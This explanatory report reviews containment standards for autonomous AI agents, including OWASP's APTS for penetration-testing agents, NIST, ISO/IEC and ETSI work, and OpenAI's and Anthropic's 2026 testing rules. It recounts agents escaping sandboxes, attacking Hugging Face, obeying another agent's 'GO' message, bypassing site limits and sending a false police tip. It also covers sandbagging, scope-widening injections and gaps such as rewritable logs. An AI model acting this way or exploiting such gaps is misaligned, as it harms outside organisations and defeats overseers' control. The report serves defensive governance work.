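OWASP's Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS) has rules on targets, permissions and stopping a test. It leaves hacking techniques to older testing guides. Astra, a security company that sells an autonomous penetration testing platform, calls APTS the first formal governance standard for these platforms.

OWASP published version 0.1.0 of APTS in April 2026 and lists no later version on the project's page. It classes APTS as an incubator project, its category for early-stage work. Version 0.2.0 may include a check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A proposal on the project's GitHub page would introduce this check as optional advice first. The check would be useful for containment because an agent that holds back during a test can make a weak barrier look strong.

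### Tiers and autonomy levels

OWASP's *APTS* has 173 requirements in eight domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Which systems the platform may test |
| Safety controls | 20 | Limiting damage, stopping the platform and isolating it |
| Human oversight | 19 | Approvals, escalation and operators' qualifications |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | What the platform may do without a person |
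| Auditability | 20 | Logs and evidence |
| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Attempts by a target to mislead the agent |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | AI providers, customer data and keeping customers separate |
| Reporting | 15 | Whether findings are true and what the test covered |

The requirements fall into three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, meant to ensure that the platform stays within scope, stops immediately on command and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, bringing the total to 157, and is meant to provide tamper-proof records and findings that outsiders can verify. Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous operation. OWASP marks most requirements MUST and some SHOULD. In standards, SHOULD usually means a recommendation that an organisation can depart from for a good reason.

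APTS also defines four autonomy levels. At Level 1 (assisted), a person chooses the target and the technique, and the agent carries out one technique at a time. At Level 2 (supervised), it can chain several steps within one phase of a test while a person monitors and approves. At Level 3 (semi-autonomous), it can complete a whole attack using types of action a person approved beforehand. In a test of an online retailer, it might go from a forgotten login page to the customer database without further approval. At Level 4 (autonomous), the agent can run campaigns against several targets without intervention.

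One Level 4 requirement concerns "dynamic scope adjustment and target discovery", while Tier 1 requires scope enforcement to be immutable. The two are compatible only if the customer sets an outer limit in advance and the agent adjusts the scope within that limit.

### Limits on the agent's actions

Six requirements bear most directly on containment. OWASP marks all of them MUST, but spreads them over the three tiers.

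| Requirement | Subject | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| SE-006 | Checking scope before each action | 1 |
| SC-009 | Kill switch | 1 |
| SC-020 | Action allowlist enforced outside the model | 1 |
| SC-019 | Integrity of the sandbox and containment boundary | 2 |
| AR-020 | Audit trail isolated from the agent | 2 |
| AL-028 | Containment verification for Levels 3 and 4 | 3 |

The scope check (SE-006) is fairly simple while the agent attacks from outside, because the harness can compare each address with the customer's list. It becomes harder once the agent is inside. If the agent runs a command on the retailer's server that contacts the payment company, the connection starts in the retailer's network and bypasses the vendor's gateway. SE-013, the requirement on movement between machines, applies only from Tier 2.

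The allowlist (SC-020) determines which tools the agent can use. *Safety Controls*, OWASP's implementation guide for that domain, recommends keeping it in a file whose changes go through the same review as the platform's code. The entries also need to limit how the agent uses each tool, since an agent allowed to send web requests could send them anywhere unless the allowlist also specifies permitted destinations.

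The guide warns vendors not to treat an allowlist in the model's instructions as enforcement. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, another vendor's guidance, also rules out relying on instructions alone where the stakes are high, but uses them for boundaries too vague to express in code.

Instructions are especially weak protection for a security agent because much of what it reads comes from systems that an attacker may control. A page on the retailer's server could claim that the owner has just added the payment company to the test. Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, point out that existing guardrails were developed for chatbots and assume trusted input, human supervision and text-only output. None of these assumptions holds for an autonomous tester. At Tier 1, APTS requires platforms to reject false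 claims of authority and attempts to persuade the agent to widen its scope.

The guide also warns against giving the agent a general command line, because the allowlist then permits any command the model generates. Most penetration testing relies on one, so vendors may find SC-020 the hardest Tier 1 requirement to meet in full.

### Stopping a test

The guide describes a kill switch with two phases. The platform stops launching new actions within 5 seconds and cuts all connections within 60 seconds. These limits are more precise than the American agencies' advice to stop agents "rapidly". The halt must work independently of the platform's other emergency steps, so that a logging failure can't delay it.

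Some conditions should end the test automatically. The guide suggests checking each production system every 60 seconds and ending the test if a service fails five checks in a row. Under that rule, the retailer's checkout could be down for four or five minutes before the test ended, although the first failed check should already have alerted someone.

A platform should also stop when the total risk of its recent actions gets too high. For this Tier 2 requirement, the guide gives a formula in which older actions count for less:

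current risk = base risk × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time in hours since the action, and λ is 0.1 for an ordinary test or 0.05 for a sensitive environment. In an ordinary test, an action loses half its weight in about seven hours. But the guide also suggests, as an example, giving half weight to anything more than five minutes old. Two vendors could therefore both cite the guide even if one's platform discounted risk about 80 times faster than the other's.

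The standard also recommends resetting the total to zero after four hours without new risk. An agent that paused overnight would therefore start again from zero, even though in a sensitive environment the formula would still count 82% of the risk after four hours. These are only suggested defaults, but many vendors will probably copy them.

### The sandbox and the audit trail

For the sandbox requirement (SC-019), the guide recommends running the agent in a lightweight virtual machine or a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. A policy file should list the files, network destinations and system capabilities the agent may use. All outgoing traffic should pass through an external gateway, and the agent should have no credentials that would let it bypass the gateway. The platform should log every blocked action as a containment event and treat it as a possible incident.

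According to the guide, the list of permitted destinations is the most important part, because "if the agent can reach arbitrary IPs, nothing else in this requirement matters". The guide lists three common mistakes: vendors build the boundary into software the agent can alter, loosen the policy for one test and never tighten it again, or take an agent's refusal to cross the boundary as proof that the boundary works. Astra reports that a reviewer verifies SC-019 by trying to cross the sandbox boundary, which avoids the last mistake.

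The guide's timetable is hard to reconcile with this. It tells vendors to have the kill switch and the allowlist ready before their first test, but lets them add the sandbox "within first 3 engagements". A new platform could attack its first customer's live systems without a sandbox. The guide is only advice, and the requirements take precedence over it, but a vendor that followed it would postpone the control it describes as most important.

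The audit requirements have a similar gap at Tier 1. From that tier, a platform must keep its log as a hash chain, in which each record includes a short fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint. Changing one record breaks the chain from that point on, but an agent that can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every fingerprint. AR-020 addresses this by requiring vendors to keep the audit trail on infrastructure that the agents cannot access, but it is a Tier 2 requirement. A timestamp from a trusted outside service, which would also expose a rewritten log, is only a recommendation at Tier 3.

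### What a tier claim leaves out

A vendor can therefore claim Tier 1 for a platform that has no sandbox and keeps its logs where the agent can rewrite them. This may be acceptable at Level 1, where a person chooses every step, but it would be inadequate for an agent attacking a live shop unsupervised.

Tier 2 requires a sandbox, which a reviewer should test, but it does not require containment verification (AL-028). OWASP recommends Tier 3 for critical infrastructure and Level 4 agents, so a retailer buying a Level 3 agent could reasonably choose Tier 2. The agent would then not have to meet AL-028, even though that requirement's title includes Level 3. The retailer could avoid this by asking for Tier 2 plus AL-028.

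Tier 2 is stronger than the government guidance in one respect, because it requires vendors to track changes to the AI model, retest the safety controls after platform updates and tell customers about updates that affect the platform's behaviour. It also requires them to investigate incidents and adjust the agent's autonomy level.

### Claiming conformance

APTS has no certification body and does not require an outside audit, so the assessor who documents a platform's conformance may work for the vendor. OWASP provides a template for conformance claims, a guide for evaluating vendors and a set of acceptance tests that customers can run. Each requirement has an identifier, such as APTS-SE-001, and a longer form of the identifier, for use in contracts, includes the version of the standard.

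Astra advises buyers to demand evidence for each numbered requirement, since a claim without it is "indistinguishable from marketing claims". That is good advice, and it applies to Astra's own claim in the same article that it designed its platform "in alignment with" all eight domains. Astra doesn't give a tier or publish a completed conformance claim there.

Astra's statement is the clearest sign of adoption so far. The project has 14 contributors and 714 stars on GitHub, which show interest but not use. OWASP lists finance, healthcare and government under "industry usage" without naming any organisation.

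OWASP's page lists Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma as project leaders, but not their employers or any financial interest they may have in testing platforms. Vendors often help write standards because they know the products, so a tie to a vendor would not be improper. But buyers should be able to see it, especially when the standard sets how much a vendor may leave out of Tier 1.

Public criticism of the standard began within days of its publication. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026) argued that it had problems nobody was discussing, and that a human tester works with judgement and "architectural intuition" as well as a list of permitted targets. APTS can't give an agent that intuition, but it requires platforms to refer unexpected findings and doubts about scope to a person. This is a reasonable substitute if the agent recognises that something is odd.

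### A certificate without a named issuer

Some vendors already advertise certificates. CodeWall's *Safety & Guardrails* says the company's testing agent is certified under Adversarial Cyber Agent Proof (ACAP), which it calls an independent framework. ACAP scores an agent on six measures of performance, such as how many vulnerabilities it finds, how quickly it works and how often it raises false alarms. An agent fails automatically, whatever its score, if it does not pass all five safety gates. It must stay within scope, resist malicious instructions in what it reads, avoid destructive actions, support its findings with reproducible evidence and keep to its time and computing budget.

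Automatic failure is a sensible rule because it stops a vendor from making up for an out-of-scope attack by finding more vulnerabilities. But CodeWall doesn't say who issued the certificate, who ran the tests, or which version of the agent they examined. It also publishes no results, so a buyer has nothing to check.

The gates also test how the agent behaves, not how it is contained. None of them covers a sandbox or a kill switch, although CodeWall says users can stop any test from its dashboard. An agent could behave perfectly throughout the ACAP tests and still have nothing to limit the damage if it misbehaves later.

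### Testing authorisation and honest reporting

Independent researcher dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes a narrower framework than APTS, with five properties and a pass-or-fail test for each. Three of them concern truthful reporting. A check outside the model must accept the evidence for every finding. If the agent overstates a finding, the harness must reduce it to what the evidence supports instead of deleting it. Finally, the harness must calculate how severe a flaw is by a fixed rule:

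demonstrated severity = min(standard score, cap for the impact shown)

Suppose an agent makes the retailer's login page return a database error but takes no data. The standard score is low, so the demonstrated severity is low too. If the standard score were above medium, the cap would reduce the demonstrated severity to medium. The report scores the worst case separately, which helps keep it honest. This also makes testing safer, because the agent doesn't have to steal customer records to show that the flaw is serious.

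The other two properties are a tamper-evident log and enforced authorisation. For the latter, the client signs a grant that lists the permitted targets and actions, and the operator has its own local settings. The harness allows an action only if it falls within both:

permitted actions = client's grant ∩ operator's settings

The overlap cannot exceed the grant, so nothing the agent reads or decides during a test can widen its scope. The grant must also be unexpired, unused and addressed to that harness.

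The trial used NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos also developed. It passed five of six authorisation tests. It accepted a valid grant, refused an altered grant and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and removed an unauthorised machine from its local list of targets. In the sixth, the main target was outside the grant, but the harness began reconnaissance on it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed. If an operator entered the payment company's address by mistake, this version would apparently start scanning it.

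NeuroSploit had passed all 312 of its automated software tests, including 27 on authorisation and scope. Those tests missed the gap, which was found only by directly trying to start a forbidden test. A vendor assessing itself against APTS could have offered the passing results as evidence in good faith.

The log did better. It revealed altered and missing records, but protection against someone rewriting the entire chain exists only as a design.

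There is less evidence on truthful reporting. In one test on a deliberately vulnerable website, NeuroSploit reported 27 findings in about three and a half hours, but dos Santos did not measure how many were correct or how many flaws it missed. On a similar site known to contain a serious database flaw, it deployed 245 specialised agents and confirmed no flaws. The strict evidence rule spares customers false alarms, but it also means a retailer can't take an empty report as proof that its shop is secure.

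Dos Santos reviewed four other research systems and found no description of enforced authorisation or a tamper-evident log for any of them. The comparison is weak evidence because dos Santos rated all the systems, including NeuroSploit, alone and relied mostly on published papers for the others. Commercial platforms may well do better.

APTS is much broader than the framework, whose five properties don't include a kill switch, human approvals or a separate sandbox. The framework's advantage is that it lists twelve specific attacks on scope, though dos Santos has yet to run most of them. The twelve include redirecting the agent to an unauthorised site, disguising an address by writing it in another format, and changing where a domain name points during a test. An APTS assessor could use the list to check compliance with SE-006. The tested version of NeuroSploit would fail that requirement,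 so it could not honestly claim even Tier 1.

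## What are the formal standards bodies writing about AI agents?

No formal standards body appears to have published a standard for containing AI agents as of December 2026. Several are working on related subjects, mainly how to identify an agent, what it may access and how people should oversee it. OWASP could release APTS as soon as its contributors were satisfied with the text. A formal body must first get countries or a wide range of interested groups to agree, which takes longer but usually gives the standard more authority with governments and large buyers.

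### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars: helping industry develop agent standards and keeping the US influential in international standards bodies; supporting open-source protocols for agents; and researching agent security and identity. The main aim is for people to adopt agents with confidence, so containment is at most part of it. The most relevant work is in the research pillar, where NIST is developing security evaluations that would let consumers compare agents. These could become a common containment test, although that isn't their stated purpose.

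In January NIST asked the public for information on securing agents. The topics included weaknesses unique to agents, human supervision and escalation, testing before deployment, and monitoring and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A containment standard would need to cover nearly all of these. The October practices, which the same NIST centre co-wrote, deal with many of them but are only advice.

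NIST has done more on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. A company's systems could then recognise which agent is making a request, check that it is genuine, decide what it may do and trace its actions back to a responsible person. One possible use is a defensive agent that analyses security information and recommends or takes action.

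The paper raises, but does not answer, the question of how an operator can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. This is the central difficulty in penetration testing. The project also excludes, at least at first, agents from untrusted outside sources, which is what OpenAI's agents were from Hugging Face's point of view.

Comments on the paper closed on 2 April. NIST has since published two blog posts, and still plans a practice guide with examples built in its own laboratories from commercial products. The first post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, comes closest to a containment clause. It advises organisations to put agents that run on a user's own computer inside a "hardened and secured harness", and suggests a sandbox as a further option, but doesn't specify how to test either. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*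 by Booth (2026), came out on 27 October and continues the series on identity.

The planned security overlays could be more useful to an assessor. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one kind of system. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an overlay is a fully specified set of controls with added guidance, so one for agents might replace "limit access where possible" with a list of settings to check.

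NIST proposes five control overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. It issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists no draft for agents. The latest entry, from 20 October, announces that the project was renamed because an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

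The overlays also have a narrower purpose than containment, which is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A laboratory could protect its own information and users and still let an agent attack someone outside it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST released on 9 November, has a similar limit. It gives standards writers a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, sorted by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Common terms would help in a field where "harness" has several meanings, but a containment standard also has to deal with attacks by AI systems.

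### Why identity standards don't contain an agent

Much of NIST's identity work builds on standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical protocols. The best known is OAuth 2.0. A service issues the agent a token with specific permissions, so the agent doesn't need the user's password, and checks the token each time the agent makes a request. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a token to a particular action. Another, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

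Under this standard, each Hugging Face credential that OpenAI's agents found in July would have needed a separate secret key, so copying it would probably have gained the agents nothing. But Hugging Face, not OpenAI, would have had to adopt the standard.

More seriously, a token restricts an agent only at services that check it, and an agent that exploits a flaw can bypass the check. NIST accepts that even a tightly limited agent may exploit vulnerabilities or use forgotten credentials to gain more power. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, who has published a paper on the subject, commented under the post that a system also needs to establish an agent's authority for each consequential action. APTS already has a similar requirement in its scope check.

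*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF groups working on how AI systems interact with websites. AI Preferences is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, and deliberately leaves enforcement to others. Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity cryptographically.

Neither would confine an agent, but Web Bot Auth could help its victims. If a laboratory's gateway signed every request leaving its network, a website could tell which laboratory's agent had visited. The Philadelphia police might then have traced Claude's false tip long before Anthropic told them. Signing would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI's agents attacked it from an application they had taken over elsewhere, and OpenAI's gateway could not have signed requests sent from there.

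The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, is at an earlier stage. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that ITU was setting up a focus group to keep agents identifiable and under human control. ITU calls it the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. ITU focus groups prepare material for the committees that write standards, but they can't approve standards themselves.

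### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, which first met in 2018. In June 2026 ISO listed more than 90 standards and projects under the committee, none with "agent" in its title. A commenter on NIST's first identity post wrote that ISO was working on standards for agent harnesses. If so, the project either is newer than the June list or belongs to another committee.

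The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Its requirements are firm, but they apply to how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls and review whether they work. An annex lists 38 controls, including monitoring and event logs, and the organisation may leave some out if it justifies doing so.

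ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a sandbox, a filtering gateway or a kill switch. A good auditor would ask a laboratory how it had assessed the risk of an agent escaping. But if the laboratory believed its supplier's test environment was offline, as Anthropic did, its documented risk assessment could still be wrong about the network.

Several other projects could support a containment standard.

| SC 42 project | Stage in June 2026 | Possible use in containment |
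|---|---|---|
| Controllability of automated AI systems | Published | Taking back control of an agent |
| Guidance for human oversight | Final draft | Deciding who watches and who can intervene |
| AI system logging | Final draft | Keeping the records an assessor needs |
| Guidance on risks in generative AI | Committee draft | Assessing risk before a test |
| Red teaming | Registered project | Attacking the barrier in a consistent way |
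| Data elements for incident reports | Registered project | Comparing incidents between laboratories |

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* is close to completion. It covers human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life, for organisations of any kind, and extends the earlier document on controllability. As its title suggests, it is advisory. The red-teaming project could be more valuable because containment has no agreed test, but it has barely started.

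### Europe and the IEEE

The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, some of which will have a special legal effect. The committee missed the European Commission's original deadline of April 2025. Its first draft to reach public enquiry was a quality management standard, in October 2025.

JTC 21 shares some work with SC 42, which appointed a representative to JTC 21 in 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). This avoids duplication, but it also means a gap in one committee's programme can easily become a gap in the other's.

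The committee's cybersecurity work will contain requirements, but the part of the AI Act it is based on mainly requires high-risk AI systems to withstand tampering by outsiders, such as the poisoning of training data. An attack on a software company by an unreleased model during a test is a different problem, and the model may not count as a high-risk system.

ETSI, another European standards body, has gone furthest. Its EN 304 223, already a full European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Two of these requirements directly concern containment. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. Developers must also keep separate environments for development and model tuning, and enforce the separation with technical controls.

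The first provision requires what the American agencies only advise, and OpenAI's package store would have had trouble meeting it. The rule on separate environments offers limited containment. It is mainly meant to protect training data and the development process, and an environment can be separate from a company's other systems and still have an open internet connection, as AISI's did. EN 304 223 also doesn't specify what an assessor would need for a containment test, such as the strength of the attacking model and the number of runs.

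In 2024 the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, published IEEE 7009, a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. It is relevant to stop mechanisms because a fail-safe system should end up in a harmless state when something breaks. A robot can often do this by standing still, but stopping a security agent doesn't necessarily stop the harm, because the agent may have left a program running on someone else's server.

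### How a consensus standard is made

Consensus in these bodies means general agreement, with no sustained opposition from any major interest on important points. It doesn't require a unanimous vote. If a country proposed an ISO/IEC standard requiring every agent test to run behind a filtering gateway, the proposal would go through the six stages set out in the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook.

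| Stage | What happens to the gateway proposal | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the voting committee members must support it, and several countries must offer experts | 12-week vote |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed vote; often a year or more |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft, and the group revises it, sometimes more than once | 8 to 16 weeks for each round |
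| Enquiry | All national members may vote; it needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week vote |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text; the committee can skip this if the enquiry produced no technical changes | 8-week vote |
| Publication | Editors correct and publish the text | A few weeks |

With a single committee round, the four votes take at least 40 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 8). Drafting and answering comments take up most of the remaining time. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, one of its working groups held 41 teleconferences in part of 2024 while handling around ten projects.

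Committees also have to avoid competing with each other. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) objected to another committee's proposed standard on testing machine-learning systems because it overlapped heavily with a document already in development. Containment would probably cause similar disputes, since it falls between AI, which SC 42 covers, and information security, which SC 27 covers.

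Actual projects take much longer than 40 weeks. SC 42 agreed to put the human-oversight guidance to a proposal vote in April 2023. The committee vote began 20 months later, in December 2024, and the guidance had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, 38 months after the agreement. ISO/IEC 42001 also took about 38 months from when the project was approved in October 2020 to publication. Smaller projects aren't necessarily faster. ISO/IEC's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems* went to a proposal vote in October 2024 and was still only a registered project 20 months later.

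Agents became much more capable in the same period. When SC 42 agreed to that vote on oversight, a language model could advise a penetration tester, but a person had to type the commands. By June 2026, when the guidance reached its final draft, OpenAI's agents were weeks away from organising their own attack on Hugging Face. AISI's Zero Energy network was too hard for the OpenAI model available in July 2026, but not for its successors a few months later. If a 38-month project named a particular model as the adversary, newer models would replace it several times before publication.

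### Is consensus too slow?

CEN and CENELEC have in effect accepted that their normal process is too slow for the AI Act. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, including a way to publish a standard after a successful enquiry without a separate final vote. Skipping the vote saves a few months at most, because drafting takes up most of the time.

The best answer to this objection is that a standard doesn't have to contain everything. Wael Diab, who chaired SC 42 in 2024, presents the committee's general standards as a foundation for other groups' field-specific standards and for open-source projects. A containment standard could likewise require that no test traffic reaches a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part, and leave the choice of gateway, attacking model and number of runs to a document that experts revise every few months. That requirement would have made sense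 before these agents existed and probably always will. The October practices were already written with the expectation that technical details will keep changing.

Cryptography offers a precedent for updating technical details separately from the main standard. The US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140-2, came out in 2001 and was not replaced until 2019, but NIST updated the lists of approved algorithms separately in between. However, a laboratory can check whether a device performs an encryption algorithm correctly by comparing its output with a known answer. Containment tests have no such answer, so far more of the substance would end up in the document that is updated more often, and whoever wrote that document would in practice decide how strict the standard was.

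Experts also disagree about how far existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST argues that today's standards and practices are the base for future agent protocols, because many problems with agents, such as shared passwords and excessive access, are decades old. A commenter from the security company Hushmesh replied that agents working across several organisations need a new foundation. Both have a point, but the summer's incidents mostly support NIST, since the agents often got in by familiar means. However, hundreds of agents also shared what they found, which was new and which existing identity standards don't address.

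Specifications that change quickly also cause problems. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data, in 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the version of 28 July 2026 as a break with the earlier standard. In February, NIST had listed the protocol among those its identity project might use, so one of the project's candidate protocols changed before the project had produced a guide. A certificate that referred to such a specification would have to name the version, and would need replacing whenever a new version changed something relevant to safety.

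### Who writes the standards, and what they know

Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. NIST, by contrast, regards industry leadership as a strength and made it the first pillar of its initiative.

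Industry involvement in containment standards is hard to avoid, because few people outside the laboratories and their suppliers have seen many agents try to escape. But the conflict of interest is unusually direct. Stricter isolation and slower tests burden the laboratory, while much of the benefit goes to outside organizations such as Hugging Face. ISO's system of national votes protects against this only partly. In 2024, SC 42's working groups had conveners from 11 countries, but a country can send a company's employee as its expert. Reserving places for victims of incidents and for security teams that defend against agents would do more to balance a committee.

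Secrecy makes the imbalance worse. Without a technical report from Google, for example, a committee that wanted to learn from Gemini's intrusions would have to rely on Google's volunteers or on statements to journalists. SC 42's project on incident reports might eventually make disclosures easier to compare, but its common form will be of little use if companies don't fill it in.

The lack of an agreed test may be the hardest problem for a committee to solve. Singh and colleagues drew on 169 sources, 29 of them standards, laws or official guidance, and found that different fields measure different things. Benchmark designers assess whether scores are comparable, cyber-range researchers describe what a range can do, and simulation standards address whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose. Experts can't agree on a pass mark until they agree on what to measure. They could, however,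 standardise how laboratories report a test before settling its pass mark.

### Could an interim specification come sooner?

ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when members can't yet agree on a full standard. It needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's voting members and skips the enquiry and approval stages. A publicly available specification is quicker still and needs only a simple majority. Either can contain requirements, and the committee must review it after three years.

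SC 42 has chosen the first of these routes, a technical specification, for red teaming, but that route isn't always fast. ISO/IEC's *Hybrid AI inference framework for AI systems*, also a technical specification, became a registered project in August 2024 and had only finished a committee vote by June 2026. If the red-teaming project moves at the same speed, its committee vote could finish as late as spring 2028.

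ETSI was much quicker because it started from a finished text, which saved most of the drafting time. The UK government published a code of practice on AI security in January 2025, ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April, and the European standard EN 304 223 followed about a year after the code.

A committee could do the same with the October practices if it first turned that American advice into firm requirements. It could also do so with APTS if it first added a sandbox requirement to the lowest tier and adapted the document for laboratories.

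## How far do laboratories' safeguards match the published requirements?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their rules for testing agents in August 2026, about seven weeks before NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices. Some of the companies' new rules are stricter than anything in the official guidance. But the companies can change these rules at will, and outsiders have checked very little of their work.

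### OpenAI's four-part plan

OpenAI divides its plan into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It started with emergency containment measures on 20 July, when it required every research sandbox to run in a small virtual machine, blocked all outgoing traffic at first, and cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory, the package store its agents had misused. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

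OpenAI's longer-term design uses technical controls to deny high-risk workloads any internet connection, direct or through another service. Network controls at the sandbox are separate from those around the whole computing cluster, so an agent that defeats the first set still faces the second. OpenAI also wants to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. It has good reason to, since on 19 July agents created new public entry points to its cloud systems.

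The one exception is a cached internet service, which high-risk workloads may still use. It gives agents web content under central controls, but in May it also let them send data out. Agents on an unrelated research job used it to reach Hugging Face with exposed credentials, and set up a small program there that relayed their requests to other websites. OpenAI now allows live fetching through the service only for workloads that are not high-risk, and decides case by case. An assessor would want to confirm that high-risk workloads receive only stored copies and can't send anything out.

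OpenAI now requires software to monitor the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

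An hour in total is much better than the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July. The new rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure, so what responders found on 27 June should now lead to a pause. However, the June alert came from a network security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI should extend the rule to alerts from network security tools.

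The alignment work is meant to make agents less likely to attack a barrier. OpenAI is building graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and is training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. In July, an agent followed such an instruction from another agent. It had paused after recognising that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems, but when the other agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and carried on.

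The incident-response plan will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. In late August, OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Much of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI published it. Under the label "Changes made", the plan lists shutdown tools and automated security tests that OpenAI "is developing". Outsiders can't tell from this which controls were already working, so an auditor would need to know the date each one took effect.

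### Anthropic's testing rules and internet suspension

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts in which Claude may have had internet access. It decided much faster than OpenAI had in June, but it had read OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier.

Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before restarting, it added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This could stop an agent far sooner than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but only if the classifier detects the attempt.

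Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices. By default, the agent runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester must also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

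Two of the practices respond to the summer's mistakes. Testers should confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish an impossible one. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, one of which turned out to be false at Irregular.

Anthropic follows these practices internally and has resumed outside evaluations under them. Irregular has also tested models for Meta and Google, so any changes it makes for Anthropic may protect those companies' tests too.

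Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations in October. This went further than the August practices, which covered only cyber evaluations and not ordinary web tasks like the one that led to the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The August practices suggest a condition for restoring access. If an outside evaluator needs the internet, Anthropic will work with it to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The same test would make sense for internal evaluations, but "reliably" should be defined numerically. At AISI, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, if a monitor caught 95% of out-of-scope runs, about 1 in 100 of the model's runs would still go out of scope unnoticed.

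### Google DeepMind, Meta and the safety frameworks

Google's and Meta's controls are harder to compare. Raftari found no technical report on Gemini's intrusions, and Meta said a supplier's misconfiguration caused its incident. Both companies have general safety frameworks, but the versions published in 2025 mainly covered other dangers.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. It pairs these levels with protections against model theft and misuse after release, and discusses monitoring for models that might undermine human control. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 lists outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, and would not release one that posed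 a high risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly tied most of its safeguards to deployment. This approach suits the July attack poorly because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These reports can reveal weak containment, but they may come too late because an agent can exploit an open connection within hours.

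A laboratory could follow its framework carefully and still test a dangerous model in an insecure sandbox. The frameworks are most useful for deciding which models need the strictest containment. OpenAI already does something similar when it sets monitoring requirements by model class.

### The main controls compared

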